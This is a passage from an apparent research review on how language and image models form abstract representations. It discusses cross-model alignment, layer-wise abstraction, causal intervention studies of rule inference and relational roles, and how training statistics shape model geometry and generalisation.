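Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to images in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They tested whether the step from "cat" to "dog" points the same way in 19 language models and 25 image models. This resembles a parallelism score in which each model is a context. Because every model has its own axes, they first found the single rotation or reflection that best aligned each pair of models, using inputs they then left out of the test.

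| Pair of models | Steps between concepts | Steps between single inputs | Positions of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Two image models | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The numbers are average cosines, and for steps between inputs they were near zero in untrained networks. Concepts score higher partly because each concept is an average over many inputs. A cosine of 0.49 between language and image models is still far from a common code, but much higher than chance.

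Two image models matched best at equal depths, whereas nearly every layer of a language model matched the deep layers of an image model and few matched the shallow ones. Shang and colleagues infer that image models build up meaning gradually from pixels, while language models have some of it from the first layer because a token is already a symbol. They averaged over all of a text's tokens, so their profile isn't directly comparable with the profiles for the last token.

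Researchers still dispute whether models converge on one representation of the world. An earlier version of the claim that models do converge was based on comparing which inputs lie close together. Koepke and colleagues tested that version and found that the evidence weakened at larger scale. Shang and colleagues didn't use that measure or test the largest models.

### Do larger models abstract twice?

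Some evidence suggests that abstraction rises and falls more than once in large models. It comes from a forum post whose writer had not released the code, so it deserves less weight than the papers. The writer gave language models very short texts and trained classifiers on the last token's activations at each layer. Some texts named one object ("An apple"), and the classifier predicted a property such as whether it was edible. Others paired two items. The hardest of these were analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", which the classifier had to distinguish from scrambled analogies.

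In a Llama model with 28 layers, properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two items in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. We would expect this order if deeper layers are more abstract. In a Llama model with 80 layers, however, relations and analogies were easiest to read in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33, and harder to read in between. A Qwen model of similar size showed the same pattern, but a DeepSeek model with a different architecture did not.

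The large models' later peak is 31 to 41% of the way through the network, roughly where the smaller model had its only peak for relations, so the early peak may be what is unusual about the large models. With only 50 analogies and a few models, it is hard to say whether size causes the early peak.

The writer also added about 100 words of filler after the items and tested whether the last token's activations still held the original information. They did, but the layers that held it best were deeper than before, and in the 80-layer model they overlapped with the second peak. Late layers can thus carry, in compressed form, a narrow fact from earlier in the text, such as how two objects are related. A feature may therefore appear deep in a network because its source is far back in the text, not because it is general.

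### Is deeper always more abstract?

An image classifier has to output "dog" for any dog, whatever its colour or background, so its target is more abstract than its input. In that case, Yang and colleagues' depth law for linear networks predicts that each layer will be more abstract than the one before. A next-token predictor has to output a specific token in a specific language, so its final layers need details about the word and language that its middle layers could leave out.

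The depth law can't produce this rise and fall, because it places every layer somewhere between the inputs and the targets, while a language model's middle layers appear more abstract than both. A plausible reason is that the meaning of the text is an intermediate result, useful for choosing the next token but absent from any single token, and a linear network can't compute such a result.

The difference probably comes more from the training target than from the kind of input. Shang and colleagues found that image models trained to fill in missing pixels agreed less with other models than image models trained to match pictures with captions, and filling in pixels also requires detailed output. Valeriani and colleagues found that image transformers represented the meaning of an image most clearly where the intrinsic dimension had fallen, whereas Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that language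 models represented meaning most clearly where the dimension was high. Some of that disagreement may come from method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and used a different kind of probe. Until someone applies one method to both kinds of model, a peak in dimension can't serve as a general marker for the layer where abstraction begins.

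## Do models use abstract representations when they reason?

Most of the evidence about layers comes from probes and similarity measures, which show what a researcher can read from a layer but not whether the network uses it. To find out whether a model relies on an abstract representation when it reasons, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. Recent experiments of this kind suggest that language models use abstract representations in short problems about rules and relationships. The evidence that a more parallel geometry makes them better at inferring hidden rules is weaker.

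### Three ways to test whether a representation matters

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a network to carry out a particular computation. One of their example computations takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. They show that a small ReLU network implements this computation, with two hidden units for each check.

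We can test such a claim with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Suppose we run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is 0. We then run it on the same input but overwrite the first two hidden units with the values they take when the first pair is 1, 0. If those units hold the result of the first check, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and answer 1.

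Patching shows whether a representation can change the answer in the predicted way. Ablation tests whether the model needs a component by deleting it and comparing the damage with the damage from deleting others, as Chang and Bergen did with bigram circuits. A third method is to train the model until the representation has the desired form, then check whether the model's behaviour improves. This method is the least specific because training can also change much else.

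### A rule that reverses without warning

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used the third method. In their task, a player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The task has two contexts, and each word's correct answer in one is wrong in the other. The context switches every 15 to 32 trials without announcement.

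After a switch, the player gives the old answer to "baf" and gets nothing. A player who learns each word separately will also get "teq" wrong the next time it appears, but one who infers that the whole rule has reversed will get it right, even though "teq" hasn't appeared since the switch. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the second new word after each switch and counted a session as showing inference if the player got significantly more than half of these right. In a session with 12 switches, that takes at least 10 correct answers.

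The comparison covered 41 sessions by people recruited online, 27 by proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 328 by 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models. Every session had passed a check that the player had learned the current rule before each switch. In sessions with inference, accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a switch. On the next trial it was above 90% for people and about 80% for models.

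People showed inference more often than the models did, and the proprietary models generally showed it more often than the open-weight ones. The open-weight models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed it in 16.2% of sessions, and their rate rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.83). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

People faced a stricter cutoff than the models, which makes the comparison between them uneven. Participants needed an overall accuracy of 80% to receive the code for submitting their work, which excluded 17 of 58 sessions, while the models only had to beat chance. A person who relearned all four words after every switch would make about four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials, for an accuracy of about 83%, and one more error per block would exclude them. The rule therefore removed many people who weren't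 inferring.

The models and the human participants also received different feedback. A person who wrongly answered "left" saw only that the answer earned nothing. According to the paper's methods, a model's prompt listed the correct answer and its reward for every past trial, whatever the model had predicted. With only two possible answers, both kinds of feedback give nearly the same information. But the models never saw their own errors, so they made their inferences from a single line that contradicted earlier ones.

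### Where the models encode the context

Zeng and Wang recorded the open-weight models' hidden states just before each word appeared and just before the answer. They measured how well a probe could decode the context, how well it generalized across conditions (CCGP), and how parallel the context directions were. They calculated these scores from correct trials only.

| Score for context | Before the word, no inference | Before the word, inference | Before the answer, no inference | Before the answer, inference |
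|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

All three scores were higher in sessions with inference. The difference in CCGP before the answer was mostly in the upper third of the layers, where it was 0.155. A probe could identify the word itself with about 0.99 accuracy in the lower, middle and upper layers, with or without inference. Only the encoding of the context seems to differ between the two kinds of session.

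Part of this difference may come from model size. Larger models inferred more often and tended to have more regular context geometry, so the sessions with inference came disproportionately from models that would have scored higher anyway. Zeng and Wang also found weaker context geometry on error trials within the sessions that showed inference, which model size can't easily explain. However, many of those errors probably came right after a switch, when the model was still using the old context. Labelling those trials with the new context would lower the scores even if the geometry were just as regular.

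### The comparison with the human hippocampus

Zeng and Wang took their test of inference from Courellis and colleagues, who in 2024 reported recordings of neurons in the human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. According to Zeng and Wang, the neurons represented both the context and pairs of stimuli abstractly while people processed a stimulus. Before the stimulus appeared, the neurons represented mainly the context this way, and mainly in sessions where people inferred the switch.

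The models only partly match this. In sessions without inference, their CCGP for context was already 0.884 before the word appeared. Zeng and Wang suggest this is because the prompt contains all past trials, from which a model can work out the current context.

An abstract representation of context is therefore not enough for inference. The scores average over correct trials throughout each block, and most of those trials come long after the switch, when the recent lines make the context obvious. Inference depends on how quickly the representation changes after a single surprising line, which a block average can't measure.

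*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports recordings from 726 neurons in 21 people during a prey-chasing task. The neurons encoded different agents' positions along mostly separate sets of directions, but a simple linear transformation could align them. The chase had no hidden rule, so the study is evidence that the hippocampus has codes that transfer between conditions, but not that people use them to infer a rule. In both hippocampal studies, the link between geometry and behaviour is correlational.

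### Does better geometry cause better inference?

Zeng and Wang first fine-tuned the open-weight models on new sessions of the task, using nonsense words that did not appear in the later tests. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Across all layers, the parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and CCGP rose from 0.591 to 0.666. Learning the task therefore makes the context code more abstract, but that may not be why the answers improved, because the training also taught the models the right answers directly.

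They then trained the original models on the geometry alone. The new loss sorted trials by context, correct response and reward, calculated the direction for each variable in each combination of the other two, and penalised each variable's directions when they weren't parallel. It never compared the model's answers with the right ones. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the second new word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

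The improvement also depended on where they applied the loss. Applying it only to the lower layers raised accuracy by 0.048, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 0.166, and applying it to the upper layers raised it by 0.206. These results make it harder to attribute the gain to extra training in general, since training the lower layers would then have helped about as much.

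But the loss also used the true context and correct response to sort trials, and it applied these labels to hidden states that the model computes before answering. Making the "left" and "right" trials differ consistently may teach the model to work out which response is correct. The gain could therefore come from better information about the answer rather than from parallel directions. A control that used the same labels to make the conditions separable, but not parallel, would distinguish these explanations.

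The size of the effects also suggests that inference depends on more than parallelism. Geometry training in the upper layers raised their average parallelism score to about 0.87, yet fewer sessions showed inference than after task training, which produced a score of 0.638 across all layers. This comparison is rough because the two scores cover different layers. The experiments show that training a model's hidden states can improve its inference, and they make it plausible that the geometry plays a causal role. The most direct test would be to swap one context's direction for the other's in a running model and check whether its answers reverse, but the experiments didn't include it.

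### Swapping people in a family tree

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) ran this kind of test on relationships between people and things. "Cognitive map" is a psychology term for an internal model of how places or things relate to each other. Their prompts stated two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a third that followed from them. They tested 11 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could infer the unstated relationships, and did about as well with invented three-letter names.

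In the first test, they replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" in the original prompt, in every layer, with the vectors that a model computed for "Eve" in "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". If the model had stored the fact "has mother Daisy" with Eve's name, it should now answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. Instead it answered as if Eve's mother were Alice.

The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second sentence still contained the vectors for "Beth". The patched vectors seem to have put Eve in the middle position of the whole family. Qin, Cohen and Reddy infer that the model represents the family's structure separately from the names and attaches each name to a role in it.

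The second test checked whether the role is the same direction for every name. They recorded the vectors for one name, such as "Daisy", when Daisy was the first person in a family and when she was the last, and subtracted one from the other. The name cancels out, leaving the difference between the two roles. They added this difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's, and the model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. The swap worked in most settings and models. This experiment is a causal test of the property that the parallelism score measures, with names as the contexts.

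The third test examined whether a model computes Carol's position relative to Alice while it reads, or stores only the two relationships and combines them when it needs to. The researchers wrote another prompt with the first relationship changed to "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then copied the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from that prompt into the original one.

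If those vectors recorded Carol's full relationship to Alice, the model should have answered "sister". It mostly answered "granddaughter", so it appears to store pairs of linked people and work out longer relationships when asked. In some cases, mostly in family trees, its answers shifted towards the copied prompt's answer, and Qin, Cohen and Reddy don't know why.

They also located some of the links between names and roles. In a transformer's attention mechanism, a "key" determines which earlier token the model consults, and a "value" holds the information it retrieves. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model has to find Beth's role from her name, then the name attached to the mother's role. They found a small set of keys and values for each step.

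They then replaced Alice's values in the second set with Daisy's. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. Qin, Cohen and Reddy call this one-way change a "false memory". The two answers contradict each other, so the model doesn't seem to use a single record of the relationship for both.

This is stronger evidence that models use abstract representations than a probe could provide, because the model itself processes the altered vectors. But the problems were very simple, with only two relationships and three names in each prompt, and the researchers ran 50 trials per condition. They describe the separation of names from roles as an approximation.

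### Attention heads that track roles

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) searched Llama3-70B for attention heads that could assign such roles. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model had to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. In an ABA pattern such as "fox lamp fox", the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern such as "fox lamp lamp", it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

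They describe three kinds of head, which act one after another:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, find the earlier token that matches the third one and mark its role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing token.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up which token has that role in the unfinished pattern.

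To separate a role from a token, the researchers compared patterns such as "fox lamp fox" and "lamp fox fox". The third token is the same in both, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. When they copied the outputs of the first two kinds of head from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other rule. To test the retrieval heads, they copied outputs between prompts that had the same rule but had the two tokens of the unfinished pattern swapped, and the answer shifted towards the other token.

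Deleting the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Deleting the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers did so only after almost all of them were gone. This shows that the model depends on the first group, but the comparison is a weak test because heads with tiny effects may contribute little to any task. The symbolic induction heads were also largely the same heads that produce "function vectors" (r = 0.82), which earlier work identified as representations of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, so these heads may serve many tasks.

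The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also retained some information about the tokens, so the roles are not completely detached from the tokens either. Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form.

### Abstraction within a prompt and abstraction in training

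The concepts in earlier sections, such as "French" or "plural noun", formed over many training steps, and the weights store what the model needs to recompute them in any new text. But the weights don't change while a model reads a prompt, so only the activations record that Alice is the grandmother, and this information disappears with the prompt.

They also depend on each other. In the family-tree experiments, a role direction measured with "Daisy" also worked for Alice and Carol in another prompt. Training must already have given the model a reusable way to represent that role, and the prompt only determined which names to attach to it.

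Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied how training creates this ability. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. For each layer, they calculated the difference between the third token's average vectors under the two rules. They then added this difference to the third token's vectors in new prompts and measured how often the model switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate.

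| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 possible tokens, two rules | 0% |
| 100 possible tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 500 or more possible tokens, two rules | close to 100% |
| 100 possible tokens, ten rules | 95% |

A model trained on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new problems of the same kind, but it didn't rely on an abstract role that the researchers could swap. It seems to have used statistics of the individual tokens instead. To test this, Li and Webb trained models on data in which each token appeared only as A or only as B, then reversed the assignments. Models with 100 tokens failed on the reversed prompts, but models with much larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

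When Li and Webb kept training the small-vocabulary models long after they had learned the task, the flip rate rose sharply, which resembles grokking. We therefore can't tell from good performance on ordinary test problems which solution a model has learned.

The architecture mattered much less than the data. A plain network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many steps to learn the task. But the small transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of attention head found in Llama3-70B, and they applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the two query tokens. This suggests that a task this simple can't fully explain how large models come to handle roles.

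In Zeng and Wang's task, CCGP for context rose in the upper layers as a session went on, even though the weights were fixed, so some of the abstraction must form within the prompt. They calculated the scores separately for each session and didn't test whether the context direction in one session matched the direction in another. So it's unclear whether the model reuses a direction from training, as it appears to do for family roles, or builds a new one for each set of nonsense words.

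The distinction becomes less clear when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each written token adds vectors that the model can use when it computes later tokens. Qin, Cohen and Reddy suggest that a model may revise its representation of the problem while it is still drawing conclusions from it. They switched off this kind of reasoning in the Qwen models they tested, and the other experiments on internal representations also measured only the model's immediate next token.

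## How much do finished models still depend on input statistics?

Li and Webb's small networks learned roles that worked for any token, but only if their training data contained enough different tokens. So a finished model's representation can work for inputs the model wasn't trained on even though its form depends on the statistics of the training data.

A representation can generalise without being independent of input statistics. For example, a model that places March between February and April because those names often occur near each other in text can use that arrangement to answer a date question that nobody has ever written down. There is good evidence that finished models generalise, but much less evidence that their representations are independent of input statistics, and a good deal of evidence against it.

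### Learning the gender of a new French noun

Grammatical gender is a good test of generalisation because it is mostly arbitrary. Nothing about a table makes the French word "table" feminine, so a French speaker has to learn its gender from words that agree with it, such as the article "la" or the adjective "verte" (green).

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, trained an LSTM and a 12-layer transformer on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They invented nouns by averaging the embeddings of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). An embedding is the fixed vector a model looks up for a word before processing it. Each invented noun replaced the rarest word in the vocabulary.

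The models saw one to ten sentences that revealed the new noun's gender, such as "j'ai vu la [noun]" (I saw the [noun]). They learned from these in a single gradient step that could change only the embeddings. The test used a different kind of agreement, checking whether the model gave the feminine "verte" a higher probability than the masculine "vert" after the noun. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy after one sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

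| Gender revealed by | Tested on | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Adjective | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| Article | Participle | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| Adjective | Relative pronoun | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Participle | Relative pronoun | 95.6% | 92.5% |

The transformer learned more slowly, which Sukumaran and colleagues attribute to the learning rate. After five sentences with articles, it reached 88.6% for feminine nouns and 98.0% for masculine ones.

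The learning step moved each new noun along the line between its two parent nouns, towards the gender in the sentence. We would expect this if the models have a gender direction that adjectives, participles and pronouns all use. But an average of two real nouns is already a plausible noun about halfway along that line, so a small update was enough. In the transformer, the step also changed the embedding of the masculine article "le", even when the learning sentences didn't contain it. Sukumaran and colleagues think the model may group words by how they occur together rather than treat gender as a property of the noun, and may use a different mechanism for each kind of agreement.

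The preference for masculine forms suggests that input statistics still matter. Both models were also about four percentage points less accurate on real feminine nouns, although the masculine and feminine test nouns were equally frequent. French has more masculine nouns, and speakers often drop feminine endings in casual use, so the models may have learned masculine as a default. Native speakers also seem to default to masculine. In a similar test, 25 of them scored above 75% when an article revealed the gender, but were almost at chance on feminine nouns when tested on a relative pronoun.

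### Invented words in newer models

Newer tests also show generalisation, though with limits. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound that follows. The study used 500 artificial word vectors, whose cosine similarity to the nearest real word averaged 0.17 to 0.24 in Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, compared with about 0.7 for real words. Almost all the vectors placed near the point for an initial consonant led to "a", and most of those near the point for an initial vowel led to "an". The models can therefore apply the rule to an unfamiliar vector if it lies in the right region.

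Verbs seem to be harder for models. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that models could use an invented verb only when they could give it a meaning like that of an existing verb. The paper concludes that models' knowledge of syntax remains tied to particular words in a way that human knowledge is not. This fits the view that classes consist of nearby examples.

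*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with invented words. The models could make sense of a word in an unusual construction. But they did not learn to avoid a phrasing when speakers consistently use another instead, as English speakers say "the child who is asleep" and not "the asleep child". To learn this, a model must detect what is missing from its data.

The amount of data may matter as well. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on the plurals of 30 invented words per language. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. Languages with more speakers presumably have more training text, but the number of speakers is only a rough proxy for the amount of text.

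### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Some tasks have exactly one right answer, so how likely that answer is as a piece of English should not matter. Decoding a shift cipher is an example. With a shift of 1, each letter moves one place forward in the alphabet, so "how" becomes "ipx", and decoding moves each letter back.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shift ciphers. Its accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in Internet text. A model that had learned to shift by any number would not show this pattern. GPT-4 also translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to the end of words, but only 13% into an invented version that adds "-uv".

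The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. The researchers made unlikely sentences by replacing words in ordinary ones, and very unlikely ones by also shuffling the words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the result for decoding a cipher, where GPT-4 scored 51% when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The probability of the input had less effect.

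Bayes' rule offers an explanation. The best guess is the sentence with the largest value of

P(coded message | sentence) × P(sentence)

Suppose the true sentence is unusual, and the model gives the coded message a probability of 0.6 if that sentence is the answer. Because the model knows the cipher imperfectly, it gives the message a probability of 0.1 if the answer is a certain wrong but ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 20 times as common, it wins by 0.1 × 20 = 2 to 0.6. A model that knew the cipher perfectly would give the message a probability of 0 for the wrong sentence, however common that sentence was. The researchers claim only that language models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they literally do it.

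The models in these tests had to answer immediately, but a model that reasons at length first could apply the rule letter by letter. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On the original tasks, it did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, but a gap reappeared when they made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

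OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it used. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. A rare task can therefore require more tokens even when accuracy is nearly the same. As models approach perfect scores on simple tasks, token counts may be the only way to see the effect of task frequency.

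*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found something similar in another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because the text "does not make sense in English". It also failed all five attempts to encode a message. The test was small, and current models may well do better than R1, which dates from early 2025. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defends the view that models do abstract, but it still reports that they follow invented rules more easily when the rules reuse familiar tokens than when they remap many tokens.

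These results are based on the model's answers, so they don't show which part of the network depends on probability. A model could represent the cipher's rule independently of any sentence and then lose the benefit of that representation in its last layers, which have to choose a likely next token.

### Why word counts give parallel directions

Input statistics affect models' errors and also the geometry of their concepts, some of which researchers can derive from word counts alone. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) did this for the parallel directions from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen".

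Their theory concerns methods such as GloVe, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. For two words i and j, we divide the probability of finding them together by the probability we would expect if they were unrelated:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

A value of 2 in M means the two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts. The method fits vectors so that their dot products match the logarithm of M.

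Suppose masculine words occur near "he" and "duke" twice as often as chance predicts, and feminine words half as often. Suppose also that royal words occur near "crown" and "duke" four times as often as chance predicts, and ordinary words half as often. When both properties affect how often words occur together, we multiply the effects, so M for "king" and "duke" is 2 × 4 = 8. The table shows M with its base-2 logarithm in brackets, except in the last two columns, which show differences between the logarithms.

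| Nearby word | man | woman | king | queen | man − woman | king − queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 2 (1) | ½ (−1) | 2 (1) | ½ (−1) | 2 | 2 |
| crown | ½ (−1) | ½ (−1) | 4 (2) | 4 (2) | 0 | 0 |
| duke | 1 (0) | ¼ (−2) | 8 (3) | 2 (1) | 2 | 2 |

Both differences are (2, 0, 2), so their parallelism score is 1. Without logarithms, they would be (1.5, 0, 0.75) and (1.5, 0, 6), with a score of about 0.65. Logarithms turn the product of the gender and royalty effects into a sum, so royalty cancels when we subtract "queen" from "king".

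The vector from "woman" to "man" has the same dot product with each nearby word's vector as the vector from "queen" to "king" does. If the nearby words' vectors span the whole space, only one vector can have those dot products, so the two vectors must be identical.

The derivation requires each property of a word to affect which words occur near it independently of its other properties. Real words don't meet this condition. For example, "queen" also occurs near "bee", so the difference between "king" and "queen" includes something that the difference between "man" and "woman" does not. Korchinski and colleagues show that the parallel structure survives a good deal of this noise because thousands of other words contribute to it.

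Removing the counts for pairs such as "king" with "queen" from Wikipedia data also left the vectors able to complete analogies almost as well as before. The table shows why, since it doesn't use how often "king" occurs near "queen". The gender direction doesn't depend on any one pair, but it still comes from the counts as a whole.

### Months in a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended this reasoning from two-valued properties to continuous ones such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are, so January appears with February about as often as July does with August. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance, the main components of the month vectors are sine and cosine waves over the year, and the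 strongest pair of waves places the months in a circle. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the same method gives an open curve.

The predicted shapes closely match word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. Karkada and colleagues also removed all counts of one month appearing with another. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others. Number words such as "one" and "two", which aren't seasonal, could not restore the circle.

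The proofs cover word vectors that are the same in every context, but a language model's representations change with context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain this improvement. The match in large models is still plausible, because networks tend to learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones and may build on them.

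### Correlated features share space

Word counts also affect superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mostly studied features that occur independently of each other. Overlap between such features is only noise, which a ReLU can filter out. The paper noted that correlated features behaved differently and sometimes merged.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Their network received a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which words occurred in a passage, compressed it into a much shorter vector and reconstructed the list. Because each entry in the list stood for one known word, they could see exactly where the network put every feature.

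Correlated words ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct its input. "December" partly activates "Christmas", which is usually right because the two often occur together. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out. The months formed a circle here too. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

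A penalty on large weights encourages this arrangement. If every word has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If the network instead compresses the list into 1,000 numbers and relies on correlations, they add up to only about 1,000. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their order for longer. How much of the input's statistics remains in the geometry therefore depends on how many dimensions the network has and how strongly training penalises large weights. Language models have few dimensions relative to what they represent, and their training usually includes such a penalty, so we should expect their geometry to keep much of the input's statistics. But this is an inference from a small network that ignores word order.

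How much an overlap between two features matters depends on the inputs as well as the geometry. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) multiplies three quantities: the overlap between the features' directions, how often both are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. An overlap of 0.5 between features that are active together in 1% of inputs, with an average product of 4, gives 0.02. An overlap of 0.1 between features that are active together in 50% of inputs, with an average product of 0.4, gives the same result. Two features that are never active together score 0, however much their directions overlap.

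Regular geometry can also arise without such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so no pair was more frequent than any other. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates of cities the probe was not trained on (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Keeping only the directions in the network's representations that encode the map lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The network learned coordinates because the task required them. A circle of months in a language model could come from correlations in the input, from the demands of the task, or from both.

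### What would show full detachment?

A model could not learn the order of the months from a corpus with no seasonal patterns, so a test of detachment can only show whether a representation still depends on statistics irrelevant to the concept, such as word frequency.

A direct test would be to train several language models on each of two versions of a corpus that contain the same information about gender but differ in how often feminine words occur. Researchers would then compare the two groups' parallelism scores for gender, the lengths of the gender directions, and the models' accuracy and number of reasoning tokens on rare and common words. If the groups differed no more than models trained on the same text, the representation of gender would be detached from how often feminine words occur. It would be fully detached only if the same held for every other irrelevant statistic.

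None of the studies discussed here has produced this result in a language model. Yang and colleagues' law for linear networks gives some reason to doubt that one would, since a concept's final parallelism depends on the inputs unless the targets are perfectly abstract. The closest result for real text is that parallel directions and circles survived after researchers deleted the most relevant word pairs, but those experiments used word vectors and left the other evidence in place. Li and Webb's large-vocabulary networks came closer in one respect, because they could handle tokens in new roles. However, they learned from artificial patterns, and Li and Webb did not vary how often each token occurred.

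## Do networks pass through the stages described for children?

Young children, like networks, can often use what they know only in the situation where they learned it. Several psychologists have proposed that children learn to apply their knowledge more widely in stages. Networks also tend to learn surface statistics before more general patterns, so they may pass through similar stages. Two theories of child development make predictions specific enough to check against networks.

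### Piaget and Karmiloff-Smith

Jean Piaget described four stages. Until about the age of two, children know objects by acting on them, such as by grasping or sucking them. They then learn to use words and mental images but tend to judge by one feature at a time, so a five-year-old may think pouring water into a taller, thinner glass makes more of it. From about seven, children can undo the pouring in their minds and see that the amount hasn't changed, but they can reason this way only about real objects. From about eleven, they can also reason from hypotheses.

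Piaget claimed that the stages come in a fixed order, because each builds on the one before, and that a child who reaches a new stage reasons in the new way about many subjects. He knew of exceptions to the second claim. For example, children realise that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number well before they realise that flattening a ball of clay doesn't change its weight.

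Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, thought that children go through a similar process separately in each area of knowledge. She called it representational redescription, and her book *Beyond Modularity* (1992) divides it into four levels. At the implicit level, a skill works as a whole and the child can't use its parts for anything else. At level E1, the child has re-encoded the skill in a simpler form that other parts of the mind can use, though the child may not be aware of it. At E2 the child is aware of it but can't yet put it into words, and at E3 the child can.

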